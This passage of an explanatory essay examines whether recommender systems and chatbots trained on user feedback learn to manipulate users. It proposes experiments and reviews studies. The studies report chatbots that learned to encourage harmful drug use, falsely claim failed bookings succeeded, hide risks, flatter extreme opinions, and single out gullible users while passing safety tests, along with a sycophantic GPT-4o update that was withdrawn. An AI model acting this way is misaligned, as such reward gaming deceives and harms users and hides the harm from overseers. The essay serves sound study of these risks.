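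A platform will predict the first group better simply because it has more data on them. So researchers would have to show both groups the same randomly chosen videos, train a new model for each group on the same amount of data, and compare the models' accuracy. If Ruth had come to want football every evening instead of half of them, a new model would predict her choices more accurately, even without her old history.

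No platform appears to have published this test. The closest is an analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon customers in HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI*. It uses Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. The barrier rose significantly over time, but the way of calculating it skewed the sample, so the result may not apply to Amazon customers in general. The analysis also doesn't show that anyone became more predictable. The barrier may have risen because Amazon's system became slower to detect changes in people's tastes, and without a group of customers who had no recommender, it is hard to know the cause.

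### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the forum exchange, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but makes those who do click more polarised. A greedy system would choose the popular item. A system with only a weak incentive to change people would too, because it would lose too many clicks by choosing the other, so the test would miss that incentive. If both items got the same immediate response, the system would lose no immediate clicks by choosing the polarising one, and even a weak incentive could affect its choice.

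A platform could run the experiment like this:

1. Find pairs of familiar types of clip for which the ranker predicts the same immediate response, and check that viewers do respond equally.
2. Randomly assign viewers to see one type or the other for several weeks, then give everyone the same feed, as Google did with advertisements. Any remaining difference in viewing is a lasting effect of the clips.
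3. Let the normal recommender choose between the two types for new viewers, and count how often it picks the one that increases later viewing.

If the clips in step 2 have no lasting effect on how much people watch, existing demand looks like the better explanation. If they do have an effect but the recommender picks each type about half the time, it is greedy and the change is a by-product. If it consistently favours the type that increases later viewing, something has selected for that effect.

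To find out where the recommender's preference came from, engineers could retrain the model without any reward for later engagement, leaving the weights and settings unchanged. If the recommender was planning, the preference should disappear. If years of A/B tests produced the preference, it should remain until someone changes the settings.

The third step needs relatively little data. About 5,000 independent choices would be enough to distinguish a 52% preference from an even split, though the platform would need many different pairs of clips to rule out a coincidence. The second step could take millions of viewers, because lasting effects are small. TikTok withheld a safeguard from 15 million people for months, so a company like it can run a test of that size.

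A clip can also raise Ruth's later viewing just by helping her find a channel she likes, so the researchers would need to ask people what they want, before and after, and whether they are glad of any change. Outsiders could attempt part of this with a browser extension that inserts matched posts into people's feeds, but they couldn't retrain the ranker, so they couldn't separate planning from the company's own testing.

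## Does the same pressure appear in chatbots trained on user feedback?

Some of the researchers who studied recommenders have applied the same argument to chatbots, partly because outsiders can download a language model, train it on any reward they like and read everything it writes, whereas they can't retrain YouTube's ranker.

### A feed chooses, a chatbot writes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. Traditionally the scores came from paid annotators, or from models trained to imitate them. Some companies also use reactions from the chatbot's users, such as a thumbs-up, which cost almost nothing to collect.

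The argument about recommenders also applies to chatbots trained on user feedback, because their reward also depends on how a person reacts. Anything that improves the reaction raises the reward, including both better answers and changes that make the user more gullible.

But Ruth's video app can only pick from existing clips, while a chatbot writes her a message in response to what she has just told it. The app also learns about people largely from clicks, whereas a chatbot has been trained on millions of arguments, apologies and sales pitches before it gets any user feedback. It is unclear whether recommenders model people in the thick sense, but a language model that can explain why a lonely person might fall for flattery plainly has some knowledge of how people feel and choose.

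This makes some harmful strategies easier to find. An app that tries clips at random may never find the sequence of ten that would change Ruth. A chatbot can already write a flattering reply, so training only has to make such replies more common.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. Two of the researchers had also worked on the recommender simulation with tastes on a circle. They built four kinds of conversation:

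- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to put the user off the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
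- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

In each round of training, the model talked to users and the researchers collected its best- and worst-rated conversations. An algorithm called KTO then made replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst less likely. The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

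Few real people would give a chatbot good feedback for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers also ran the therapy conversations with groups in which most users didn't reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Many of these details suggested that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held with other cues.

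An invented example shows why training favours treating users differently. Suppose that 20 users in a thousand approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 20% of the time, while the other 980 do the reverse. If each user rates one response, a chatbot that is cautious with everyone would get an average of 886 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone would get 214. A chatbot that encourages the 20 and is cautious with the 980 would get 900. The company might not notice a 1.6% gain in its average rating, but training would still reward it.

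The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users scored no differently on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing general safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in booking conversations. There, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

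Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They warn that this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so reading it doesn't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The therapy conversations lasted for a single reply, so the model could not gain by changing anyone and instead exploited a weakness the user already had. The advice conversations are closer to Russell's argument, because users who gave in to temptation enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, so the model got higher ratings by changing what people did. But Williams and colleagues wrote that rule into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and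 the behaviour was no more harmful than with one or two. The study is good evidence that training can find and exploit people who reward bad behaviour, if such people exist, but it provides little evidence about long-term planning.

### Hearts from real users

Meta ran a related experiment on users of its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew on how recommenders learn from clicks and likes. They trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens for about one reply in a thousand. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies with a high predicted chance of a heart, as well as for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

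In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot also said goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes closed conversations that the user had not finished. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot was rewarded for a heart on its current reply, so it learned to create the moments when people give hearts, even if that ended the conversation. A system trained to maximise the time people spend would be unlikely to do this. Hearts correlate with later use, but that doesn't show that getting people to give more hearts makes them come back.

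### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to give users undeserved flattery or agreement. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

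The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's testing did not stop the release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with more than forty current and former employees that engineers had made many candidate versions. Four employees said that users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate people and keep conversations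 going.

This is a clearer case of outer-loop selection than TikTok's withheld safeguard, because OpenAI is known to have released the version that brought people back more often. But the higher return rate doesn't show that HH changed anyone, since people who already enjoyed praise would also have come back more often. The evidence is therefore stronger for selection to exploit users' existing tastes than for selection to change them.

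Public complaints led OpenAI to correct the worst of the sycophancy within days by going back to a March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly fifty cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these crises the chatbot caused.

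In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. That month OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from devoted users, though only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day.

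### Do people prefer a flatterer?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 1,604 people considered a quarrel, either invented or from their own lives. People who got sycophantic replies rated them 9% higher in quality than others rated non-sycophantic replies, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was 13% higher. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. But in the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so those conversations don't show whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot to a fair-minded one.

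In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Afterwards, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, whereas those who chose the challenging one tended to value its objectivity.

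The same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with one of these chatbots or with none. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take their problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. This is evidence that a chatbot's manner can change its users, but the researchers set that manner themselves; it did not result from training.

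Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no evidence that people preferred a more sycophantic chatbot. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and sharing money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task, although this difference could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024, though every model favoured the user's side.

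These results are compatible if people like some affirmation but not an unlimited amount. They may also want more of it when discussing a break-up than when choosing investments. A company selecting for user approval would then settle on the level most people like, which could still be too much for someone losing touch with reality.

Feedback from real conversations also suggests that this pressure exists. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe signs of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had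 drafted, but a thumbs-up given before then would still count if a company trained on it.

Time spent chatting is harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. These messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both prompt such messages and talk for longer.

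### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A chatbot that flatters people mostly agrees with what they already think, but chatbots are also very good at arguing people out of their views. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

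Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without their noticing. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

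| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in overall attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the true figure could be zero. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people, since it raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, usually briefly, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The comparison may also overstate the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test on the same platform, the effect of a directed conversation about social media shrank by about 40% in three weeks.

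People in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else. If those intentions predict behaviour, training on return visits would discourage this kind of persuasion.

Both studies measure what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, not what training on user feedback would lead it to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates a model's efficacy, meaning how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, from its propensity to use manipulative techniques. An incentive to manipulate is different from both because it depends on the reward.

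Suppose a chatbot could easily convince Ruth that the council is right. If she gives a thumbs-up to any clear answer, whatever she ends up believing, her ratings won't train it to change her mind. Training would favour persuasive answers only if people who came to agree with the council gave better ratings or returned more often, and if the reward counted those later reactions. In that case, a chatbot that was better at persuasion would earn more reward by changing minds. By contrast, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users needed very little skill at changing minds, because users rewarded it for agreeing with them.
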